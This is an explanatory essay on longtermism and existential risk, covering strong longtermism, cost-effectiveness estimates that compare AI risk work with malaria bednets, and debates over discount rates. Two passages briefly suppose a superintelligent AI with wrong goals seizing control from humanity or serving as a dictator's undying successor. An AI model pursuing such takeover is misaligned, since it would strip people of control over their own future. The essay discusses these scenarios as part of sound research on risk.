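# Longtermism, existential risk and the dispute with near-term AI governance

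## What is longtermism, and which disagreements does it raise about AI?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, and the view is now central to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Longtermists ask how present choices will affect people thousands or even millions of years from now. By comparison, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that calls to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually concern decades, or perhaps a century.

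The usual argument for longtermism is that future people matter morally as much as people alive today, that there may be a very large number of them, and that we can affect how their lives go. Many longtermists conclude that research on risks to humanity's survival deserves priority, especially research on risks from artificial intelligence. Some researchers in AI ethics object that this draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Other critics share the worry about extinction but think that too many of their colleagues work on governance and security, and too few on the technical problem of making AI systems safe.

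### Value and duty

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future. This goes further than plain longtermism, which only puts the far future among our main priorities. Someone who wants governments to spend heavily on the safety of people in the year 3000, and just as heavily on poverty now, can be a longtermist without being a strong one.

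"Most important" is ambiguous, though, and Greaves and MacAskill separate two readings. One is axiological, meaning that it concerns how good or bad our options are. On this reading, in the most important decisions people face today, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time is wasted, and they judge each option by the information available when someone chooses it rather than by how it turns out.

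This claim applies only to how a society or a person should spend money when any cause is eligible, and to which career a person should choose. They don't think near-term benefits are small. Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, and they claim that the best far-future options are many times better than even this. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney consider a broader view, on which far-future effects determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. They think the standard arguments establish only a minimal version, and they leave open which of the two is more plausible.

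On the other, deontic reading, far-future effects are the most important factor in what we *ought* to do. Someone can easily accept the claim about value but resist this claim about duty. Most people would agree that giving a kidney to a stranger does more good than keeping it, but few think they are obliged to give one. Common-sense morality includes prerogatives, such as favouring one's own family and projects, and constraints, such as not breaking a promise just to get a slightly better result. Greaves and MacAskill reply that on any plausible moral theory of this kind, their case about value is enough to support a parallel conclusion about duty.

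Mogensen argues against this step in *Staking Our Future*, a 2019 working paper that responds to an earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The step needs what he calls the Stakes Principle: when enough value is at stake, prerogatives and constraints become insignificant by comparison, and one ought simply to do what is best. Mogensen thinks there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. Choices that change the distant future usually change who is born, so the people who come to exist cannot easily complain that a different choice would have been better for them. If duties to people depend on such complaints, we might be able to bring about a better future without owing it to anyone. So a government could accept everything Greaves and MacAskill write about value and still hold that it owes more to its present citizens.

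### Existential risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be an example of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example of a permanent bad outcome that people survive: a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes.

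Bostrom divides existential catastrophes short of extinction into three classes. In permanent stagnation, humanity never comes close to the technology it could have had, perhaps because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it. In flawed realisation, humanity gets the technology, but in a dismal form that it cannot correct. In subsequent ruination, things go well at first, but later developments permanently destroy humanity's good prospects.

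The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest with the heat death of the universe. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that such an end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Bostrom writes "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we should value. If our descendants changed so much that biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a disaster. Conversely, an existential catastrophe can happen even if the species survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves a population of humans much as we have conserved giant pandas.

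The part of the definition about lost potential therefore depends on a view of what a good future would be. Two people can agree on every fact about a possible world government but disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe. They are much less likely to disagree about whether a plague that kills everyone would be one.

### How the idea developed

Concern for later generations is old, but the modern argument owes most to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, even though the second kills only another 1% of the population. He reasoned that civilisation is a few thousand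 years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so extinction would cut off nearly all of human history. Nearly all of the loss would consist of people who are never born.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should treat reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four". His 2013 paper extended the case beyond utilitarianism and added the classification described above. In it, he also attributed most existential risk in the foreseeable future to human activity, because humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with advanced biotechnology or machine intelligence. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though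 he conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

In his Rutgers University doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) sets out the reasoning behind longtermism in steps. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the expected value of the future (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is astronomically great. Some actions we could take now are expected to shape the path our descendants take in ways that are "not-ridiculously-small". If all this is right, what matters most in expectation is to do what is best for that path. Beckstead adds that words such as "important" and "best" refer only to good and bad consequences for the world, so his thesis is about value rather than duty. Because the value of the future and our power to affect it are separate premises,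 critics can reject either one and still accept the other.

Two books then brought the argument to a general audience. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) concentrates on existential risks and estimates the probability of each of the main ones. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) pays more attention to improving the future if we survive. His leading example is the abolition of slavery, which he presents as a moral change that might well not have happened and may now last as long as humanity does. *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume of about 600 pages from Oxford University Press, followed in 2025 with contributions from supporters and critics. One of its editors, David Thorstad, is a critic who published the paper "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" in 2024.

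Much of this work came out of two institutes at the University of Oxford, both now closed. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. According to its farewell page, the institute faced "administrative headwinds", and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* noted at the time that the faculty had not published its reasons, so it would be rash to treat the closure as a verdict on longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute, where Greaves and MacAskill wrote their paper, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025.

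The research has continued since both Oxford institutes closed. Cambridge has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Forethought published *Beyond Existential Risk* in January 2026. The Future of Humanity Institute counts AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it helped to start, so some of the people who now argue over the balance between the two belong to the same intellectual tradition.

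### Four kinds of work on AI

Alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. One example is a proposed method called debate, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe in *What Is AI Safety?*. Suppose an AI system gives an answer that is too hard for its human supervisor to check. A second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the answer, and the first has to defend it. The supervisor may be able to tell which system won even if she could not have judged the answer unaided, and her verdict can then guide further training.

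Frontier AI governance consists of rules and institutions aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems. One example would be an international agreement to cap the computing power developers use. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions such caps as one way to give humanity more time to deliberate before it makes irreversible decisions.

Near-term AI governance means the rules and institutions aimed at harms AI causes now or within a few years, such as discrimination, surveillance and job loss. An example would be a law requiring employers to test their hiring software for bias against women.

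Security work means testing existing models for misuse and attacks, and defending against them. In red-teaming, for instance, testers pose as malicious users and try to get a model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical.

These labels sort work by its aim, but the techniques overlap. The same red team may test a model for both hate speech and weapons instructions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the boundaries to matter less. They count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems as AI safety research, and they complain that people in the field often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. They want each effort judged on its merits. That seems a sensible rule for deciding whom to invite to a conference or a parliamentary hearing. But a funder with a limited budget still has to decide which merits matter most, and disagreements about longtermism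 affect that decision.

### Three disagreements

People who argue about longtermism and AI are often arguing about different things. They may disagree about whether people matter less because they live later, or about whether it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. They may also disagree about whether we can help future people, given how little anyone knows about the distant effects of present choices. Even if they agree on all of this, they may disagree about what to work on.

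A crude formula helps to keep the first two apart. Let *w* be the weight that a future person gets relative to a living one, *N* the expected number of future people, and *d* the average expected difference that an action makes to each of them. The value of the action for the future is then roughly

*w* × *N* × *d*.

Ethics has to settle *w*, but it cannot settle *d*, which depends on how the world works and how well we can predict it. If *d* is zero, the product is zero even when *w* is at its maximum of 1 and *N* is as large as you like. If we cannot tell whether *d* is positive or negative, the product gives no guidance.

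An official who believes that a child born in 2500 counts exactly as much as a child born today could still choose to fund audits of her government's welfare-fraud detection software over alignment research. She might think that nobody can predict whether an alignment grant would make the world of 2500 better or worse, whereas wrongly accused claimants are easy to find. Or she might be more confident about the future and believe that habits of official surveillance, once established, could last for centuries, so near-term rules are her best way to help people who live later. She might also accept that alignment research does more good but agree with Mogensen that this does not settle what she ought to do.

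Conversely, someone who gives no weight to people not yet born could put alignment first because they think advanced AI may kill the people alive now.

This independence has limits. If *w* is close to zero, whether we can help future people matters little in practice, though the question still has an answer. But no answer to one question forces an answer to another, and people who fully agree about the value of the future can still disagree about the division of labour. Two people who both want above all to prevent an AI catastrophe can disagree about whether the next grant should go to alignment or to frontier governance, perhaps because they differ over how hard the technical problem is, how likely governments are to act, or what other funders already support.

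## How does the argument get from future people to existential risk?

If the value of an action for the future is roughly *w* × *N* × *d*, a very large number of future people (*N*) can make up for a very small expected benefit to each of them (*d*). Bostrom relied on this in his 2013 paper. He supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives if each lasts a century. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. He considered this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and conscious computers.

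Bostrom's sum gives the value of a small reduction in risk, but a government choosing between risk reduction and malaria prevention also needs to know what the reduction would cost. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that cost for work on asteroids, pandemics and AI. Their figures come from a June 2021 working paper, and a later version of the paper appears in the 2025 volume that Greaves and colleagues edited.

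In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold that all the consequences of our actions matter and that it makes no moral difference when they happen, so *w* is 1. Greaves and MacAskill also initially assume that the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing in it and that we should rank options by expected value. They think their conclusion survives most changes to these assumptions, but concede that discounting later outcomes even modestly would defeat it.

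### The benefit ratio

Establishing the axiological claim requires showing that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does the great bulk of its good there. Nobody could check every option, so Greaves and MacAskill reduce the problem to a single comparison, the benefit ratio. It divides the most good we can do in the far future without doing net harm in the near future by the most good we can do in the near future. If the first figure is many times the second, their claim follows, with one qualification.

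Suppose the best near-term project is worth 1 unit, and some far-future project is worth 100 units and harms nobody in the near future. The best option overall is then worth at least 100 units. Any option at least 90% as good as the best is worth 90 units or more, and at most 1 of those units can come from the near future. So at least 89 units come from the far future.

The qualification concerns options that do harm in the near future. A policy might bring 200 units of benefit in the far future but do 150 units of harm in the near future, for a total of 50. The 100-unit project is better overall, but it is only half as good for the far future, so it isn't close to the best option for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore leave out options that do net harm in the near future, and they regard this restriction as innocuous.

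For the near-term side of the ratio, they use their bednet benchmark. The charity evaluator GiveWell puts the price of saving a life at about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as a rough upper bound on what money can do in the near future, rough because some more speculative project might do better. They also set aside work against factory farming, which might be more cost-effective but would require them to compare animal and human suffering. They count only the near-term benefits of bednets. They don't rule out that handing out bednets is also the best way to help the far future, but they think this would be a suspicious coincidence.

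### How many people might live in the future?

Greaves and MacAskill begin by asking how long humanity might last. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for over 200,000 years. One estimate based on this record gives humanity an expected future of at least 87,000 years if natural hazards are the only threat. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average. But humans are more widespread and better equipped than other mammals, so longer benchmarks are also relevant. Mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

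These benchmarks aren't a forecast, but the argument doesn't need one because it relies on the expected number of future people, which can be very different from the most likely number. For example, 10 billion people per century for a million years makes 10¹⁴ people. Adding a 50% chance of no future people at all only halves the expected number. Adding instead a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises it about a hundredfold.

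Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who conservatively estimated how many lives the available territory could support in each. "Digital life" means conscious AI systems whose welfare counts in the same way as ours.

| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
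| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenario that someone takes at all seriously will dominate their average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to that average, whatever happens in the other 99.99% of cases.

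Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future people, and they think any reasonable estimate is at least this high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the Solar System scenario without digital life would be enough to produce it. They have some sympathy with readers who don't want the whole case to depend on space settlement, so they repeat their calculations with two smaller numbers. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of that same scenario, with no chance of digital minds or of settlement further out. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, covers only life on Earth.

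In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Thornley also gets 10¹⁴, but by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the full billion years the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century. Either estimate gives more than 10,000 future people for each person alive today.

The expected number of future people could be even lower than 10¹⁴. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, notes that David Thorstad has disputed the step from a habitable Earth to a huge expected population, though Wilkinson finds a reply by Richard Yetter Chappell persuasive. The step is open to question because it depends on the future risk of extinction. If that risk were 1% every century, humanity could expect to last only about a hundred more centuries, which at ten billion lives per century makes 10¹² people. Reaching 10¹⁴ requires giving some weight to the possibility that the risk falls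 much lower and stays low.

### Persistent states

A large future population supports the argument only if something we do now has a predictable effect on it. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the worry that the expected difference between our options shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects matter most.

Longtermists accept that some decisions have little predictable effect on the far future. Suppose a charity builds a school in a poor district. Its pupils will probably earn more, and their children may benefit too. But we have little reason to expect the district to be richer because of the school five centuries later, after migration, wars and new technology. The school may well have changed history, if only by changing who met whom and which children were born. Since we can't predict whether those changes are good or bad, they make little difference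 to the expected value of building it.

Persistent states are supposed to be the exception. A persistent state is a set of ways the world could be at a single moment, such that once the world is in the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. (In an earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill called these "attractor states".) Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world may settle into either in the foreseeable future. If we can act today to make the better one more likely, the expected benefit won't fade, because the world will probably stay where it settles.

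Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans are very unlikely to evolve a second time. Greaves and MacAskill count humanity's survival as one too. This fits their method a little loosely, because humanity is already in that state rather than settling into it, but we can change the chance that it stops existing. They also have to assume that future lives will be good on average and that the absence of those lives would be a loss, which some moral theories deny.

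Their other example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every domain. Such a system could take control from humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Alternatively, an authoritarian leader could get it first, conquer the world, and use AI police and soldiers to prevent any rebellion. Before he died, he could hand power to an AI successor that shared his goals. Human dictatorships often fall apart when the dictator dies, but this successor wouldn't age and could copy itself. In either case, a very large population might exist for as long as civilisation lasts, and how well people's lives went would depend heavily on the goals of the system in charge.

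### Asteroids and pandemics

Asteroid tracking is the best-documented test of whether money can reduce extinction risk. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996 and had spent $71 million on it by 2012. By then it had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. It had also tracked all of those at least ten kilometres wide in 99% of the sky.

To convert this into lives, Greaves and MacAskill follow Newberry in assuming that an asteroid of ten kilometres or more would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction if it hit the Earth, and that if we saw it coming, attempts to deflect it and to stockpile food would reduce that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, every $100 spent on the survey lowered extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying by the number of future people gives 500 million lives on the main estimate, 500 on the low estimate and 0.05 on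 the restricted one. Even on the restricted estimate, the survey did twice as well as bednets.

But NASA has already done that work, so a funder today can only pay for what remains. A ten-kilometre asteroid has about a 1 in 150 million chance of hitting us in the next hundred years. Multiplying by 1% and then by 5% gives a possible reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost up to $1.2 billion, so $100 is worth 300,000 lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low estimate and 0.00003 on the restricted one. On the restricted estimate, spending the $100 on bednets is more than 800 times better.

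For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over a century by three methods, with results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill discard the method that gives the highest risk, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves thought flawed. They take the geometric mean of the other two, which averages orders of magnitude so that the higher estimate doesn't dominate, and get a risk of about 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk by at least 1% of its size, or about 1 in 2.2 million in absolute terms. Each $100 is then worth 200 million lives on the main estimate, 200 on the low estimate and 0.02 on the restricted one.

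The last of these is just short of the 0.025 lives that bednets save. A risk of 1 in 15,000 instead of 1 in 22,000 would reverse the order, so it is fair to call this comparison a tie on the restricted estimate.

### The AI calculation

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse. They then assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The absolute reduction in risk is

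0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

$1 billion is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). That reduction is worth a trillion lives if there are 10²⁴ future people, a million if there are 10¹⁸, and 100 if there are 10¹⁴.

Greaves and MacAskill use "lives" as a unit of value. Many of the catastrophes they consider would leave a large population living badly, and they treat preventing one as equal to saving the corresponding number of people. They mention technical safety research and policy work as two ways to spend the money, but don't estimate how much of the benefit would come from each.

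| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing AI risk | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the main and low estimates, every far-future project beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, only AI still does, apart from the survey work that NASA has already finished. Greaves and MacAskill say that the benefit ratio holds even on this estimate, but they rely entirely on the AI figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

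### Which numbers are measurements?

The evidence for the cost of saving a life with bednets is relatively hard. NASA's spending and the share of asteroids it has tracked are documented. Astronomers have to estimate the chance of a large impact, but they can constrain the estimate by counting asteroids. Whether an impact would kill everyone and how much a warning would help are matters of judgement. For pandemics, the highest estimate of the risk is 12,000 times the lowest.

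With AI, every input is a judgement, and Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They do cite expert opinion on the size of the risk. In a survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2018, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level machine intelligence at 5%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1%, a fiftieth of that, which is cautious relative to what the experts believed, although there is no record of past AI catastrophes against which to check the experts. The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own estimate, and they cite no survey or study for it.

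They also give assumptions under which the argument would fail. Suppose there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives in expectation, and the same amount spent on bednets would save 25 times as many.

This result requires all three assumptions. On the restricted estimate, if the risk is 0.001% but $1 billion still removes 1% of it, $100 is worth one life, or 40 times as much as the same sum spent on bednets. If the risk stays at 0.1% but $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it, $100 is worth 0.1 lives, which is still four times as much as bednets. With 10¹⁸ future people, $100 is worth ten lives even under both pessimistic assumptions about AI.

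Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to combine the three pessimistic assumptions, but they admit that this is contentious and call these numbers one of the weakest points in their case. A sceptic's strongest objection is that the spending may not be effective enough. Someone who accepts a 0.1% risk and 10¹⁴ future people should still prefer bednets if $1 billion of AI work would prevent fewer than 1 in 400,000 catastrophes. That threshold is very low, but no one has measured whether a given research programme meets it, and the calculation includes no separate allowance for spending that backfires.

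### If none of these projects works

For anyone who distrusts all of these estimates, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could pay for research into which long-term projects are worth funding. If later governments and philanthropists acted on the results, this research could do more good than bednets, even if none of those projects now looks better.

A society could also save its money until a good opportunity appears. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin put £1,000 in trust for Boston and £1,000 for Philadelphia, to be paid out partly after 100 years and fully after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Later governments might raid such a fund, but Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 90% chance of misuse over a century amounts to a risk of only about 2% a year, which investment returns could outweigh.

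A critic who rejects the benefit ratio because the far future is beyond our influence must hold that every option available today has a negligible expected effect on it, and must be nearly certain that no better option will turn up later, with or without research. The second requirement makes the objection harder to defend, but the fallback of leaving knowledge or money to our successors works only if they use it well.

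The same reasoning is meant to apply to individuals. If $1 billion reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 donation's proportional share of that reduction is 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill point out that many organisations working on these risks accept small donations, and that small sums usually go further per dollar than large ones. They argue similarly that a graduate who could become either a development economist or an AI safety researcher would do more expected good in AI safety. Some people are uncomfortable acting on such a small chance, however, and Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

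### Why it matters how much others spend

Greaves and MacAskill say that neglectedness, or how little money and effort a problem already receives, is crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the Open Philanthropy Project was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on the problem. At that rate, spending the $1 billion in their example would have taken more than thirty years.

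Sensible funders take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to achieve less. The decline can be steep. A dollar spent on the Spaceguard Survey reduced extinction risk well over a thousand times as much as a dollar spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would. If returns on AI work fell by the same factor, $100 would be worth about 0.06 lives on the restricted estimate, only a little more than twice the figure for bednets. Nobody knows whether they would fall that far, but a funder can't assume that returns will stay the same as spending grows into the billions.

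Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of the world's economic output already went to the most valuable long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard case concerns the value of doing a little more now about a small set of risks. The claim that the far future should keep determining our priorities for decades, even after society has invested heavily in it, needs a further argument. A funder who wants to use the AI calculation today has to replace the 1% with an estimate of what the next $1 billion would achieve on top of existing spending.

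## Do people count for less because they live later?

The restricted estimate of 100 lives per $100 for the AI example depends on Greaves and MacAskill giving a person born 500,000 years from now the same weight as a person alive today. Economists who evaluate long-lived public projects usually give later benefits less weight by applying a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's present value falls for each year it is delayed.

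Even over a single century, the choice of discount rate can decide a policy. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply about how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put Stern's central rate at 1.4% a year and Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%. Preventing $1 million of damage in a hundred years is worth about $250,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $12,000 at Nordhaus's.

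### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula for the rate goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*.

Here *r* is the discount rate on consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, measured in money, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. η (eta) describes how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, which give his discount rate of 1.4%.

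Most of Stern's rate therefore comes from growth. If our great-grandchildren are four times as rich as we are, $100 will do them less good than it does us. Someone who thinks they matter as much as we do can accept this. But their wealth is no reason to discount their lives, since a death isn't less bad because the victim was well off. Growth may also fail, and if later people are poorer than we are, the same term makes an extra dollar count for more when it goes to them. Greaves and MacAskill count lives rather than dollars, so η*g* doesn't change their AI figure.

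Another reason to discount is that later people may never exist. Stern's 0.1% discount rate reflects this. Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, explains that Stern rejected pure time preference as ethically indefensible and discounted only for the yearly risk of human extinction. In the formula *w* × *N* × *d*, this risk belongs in *N*. The figure of 10¹⁴ is already an expected number of people, so discounting it again for extinction would count the same risk twice. We may also be able to lower the risk of extinction, as longtermists want to do. Pure time preference is a judgement about how much people matter, and it is the only one of the three reasons that changes *w*.

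### What a rate of 1% does to the AI calculation

The following calculation isn't Greaves and MacAskill's own, but it uses their figures. Spread 10¹⁴ future lives evenly over a million years, which makes 10⁸ lives a year. At a constant δ, a life *t* years from now has a weight of *e*^(−δ*t*). Over a period this long, the weights of all the years add up to almost exactly 1/δ, or 100 if δ is 1% a year. The 10¹⁴ lives therefore count as

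10⁸ × 100 = 10¹⁰.

Each $100 spent on AI lowers the risk by one in a trillion, so it is now expected to save 0.01 lives instead of 100, which is fewer than the 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on bednets.

| δ per year | Weighted future lives | Lives per $100 spent on AI | Relative to bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times as good |
| 0.1% | 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 4 times as good |
| 0.4% | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.025 | equal |
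| 0.5% | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.02 | four-fifths as good |
| 1% | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 | two-fifths as good |

Most of the reduction comes from raising the discount rate from zero to 0.1%, which makes the AI figure a thousand times smaller. At 1%, nearly two-thirds of the remaining value falls within the next hundred years, which Greaves and MacAskill count as the near future. The far future then contributes less than 0.004 lives per $100.

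A larger population can offset a positive discount rate for a while. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity fills the Solar System with 10¹⁹ people per century. If those people could start arriving tomorrow, $100 spent on AI would be worth 10,000 lives even at a δ of 1%. If they start arriving more than about 1,300 years from now, their contribution falls below the value of spending the money on bednets. At any constant positive rate, the same is true of a population of any fixed size if it lives late enough.

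### Arguments for a zero rate

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. Ramsey agreed and blamed the habit of discounting later enjoyments on weak imagination. Nordhaus has suggested that such views belong to the British utilitarian tradition and share its problems. But Mogensen points out that many opponents of utilitarianism accept them too. John Rawls, perhaps its most prominent critic in the twentieth century, saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing.

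Derek Parfit asked people who discount the future to give their actual reasons. Distant effects are often uncertain, and the people they reach may be richer, but we can allow for uncertainty and wealth directly. Once we have done so, there seems to be no reason left to discount for time itself. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, the cut hurts as much as it would hurt a child today, yet anyone who discounts for time itself has to say that it matters less. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death now outweighs more than 400 million deaths in 2,000 years' time.

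The philosopher John Broome raises a related problem. If earlier wellbeing always counts for more, a death in ancient Rome was hundreds of millions of times worse than a death today, which is absurd. A discounter can avoid this by discounting only what lies in the future of whoever is judging. But then people at different dates will disagree even though nobody has learned anything new. Suppose a policy would reduce wellbeing by one unit in 2100 and increase it by two units in 2200. At a discount rate of 1% a year, people in 2100 should reject it, because two units a century away count as about 0.74. By 2200 their successors, who don't discount the past, should regret that decision, and people in 2100 could have predicted this. The result is awkward for discounters but doesn't refute their view. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, notes that such regret is arguably less serious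 than making a plan you know you will later try to reverse.

The economist Tyler Cowen's objection is harder to answer. It concerns a woman who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and her date of birth affects nobody else. The later life seems better, since it is better for her and worse for no one. At a discount rate of 1% a year, though, the earlier life counts as better unless the later one contains about 2.7 times as much wellbeing.

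### Arguments for a positive rate

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought a zero discount rate on wellbeing would demand too much of the present generation. Because investments grow, a dollar we save can give later people more than a dollar. If their wellbeing counts as much as ours, we should keep saving until saving more would hurt us more than it would help them. Arrow calculated that under fairly ordinary assumptions we would have to save more than two-thirds of our income, mostly for people who would be richer than we are.

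One answer is to raise η instead of δ. If an extra dollar is worth very little to the rich, we don't need to impoverish ourselves for richer descendants, and we can still treat their lives as equal to ours. Another, from Cowen and Parfit, is that Arrow's result is alarming only if we must always do what is best. We can believe that saving two-thirds of our income would do the most good and still deny that anyone is obliged to do so. Arrow's objection therefore applies more to claims about what we must do than to claims about what would be best. It also has little bearing on the $1 billion in the AI example, which is about 0.001% of annual world output.

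Joseph Heath defends a positive rate of time preference in *Climate Ethics* (2017). He complains that philosophers almost unanimously favour zero, although a zero rate, taken literally, has "either absurd or extremely radical implications", and he finds the usual arguments against time preference much weaker than people suppose. One problem with a zero rate is that if humanity lasted forever, the undiscounted total of its wellbeing could be infinite whatever we did, and we couldn't rank our options by comparing totals. Partha Dasgupta has observed that any positive rate, however small, solves this problem. A rate of a billionth of a percent would be enough, and it would hardly reduce the weight given to wellbeing over the next million years.

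Other defenders of a positive rate appeal to democracy. They say that people discount the future in their own lives and that a government should respect its citizens' preferences. This is a reasonable argument about how a government should invest its citizens' savings, but a weaker one about the worth of other people's lives. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next year hasn't expressed a view about people born in 2500, who have no vote.

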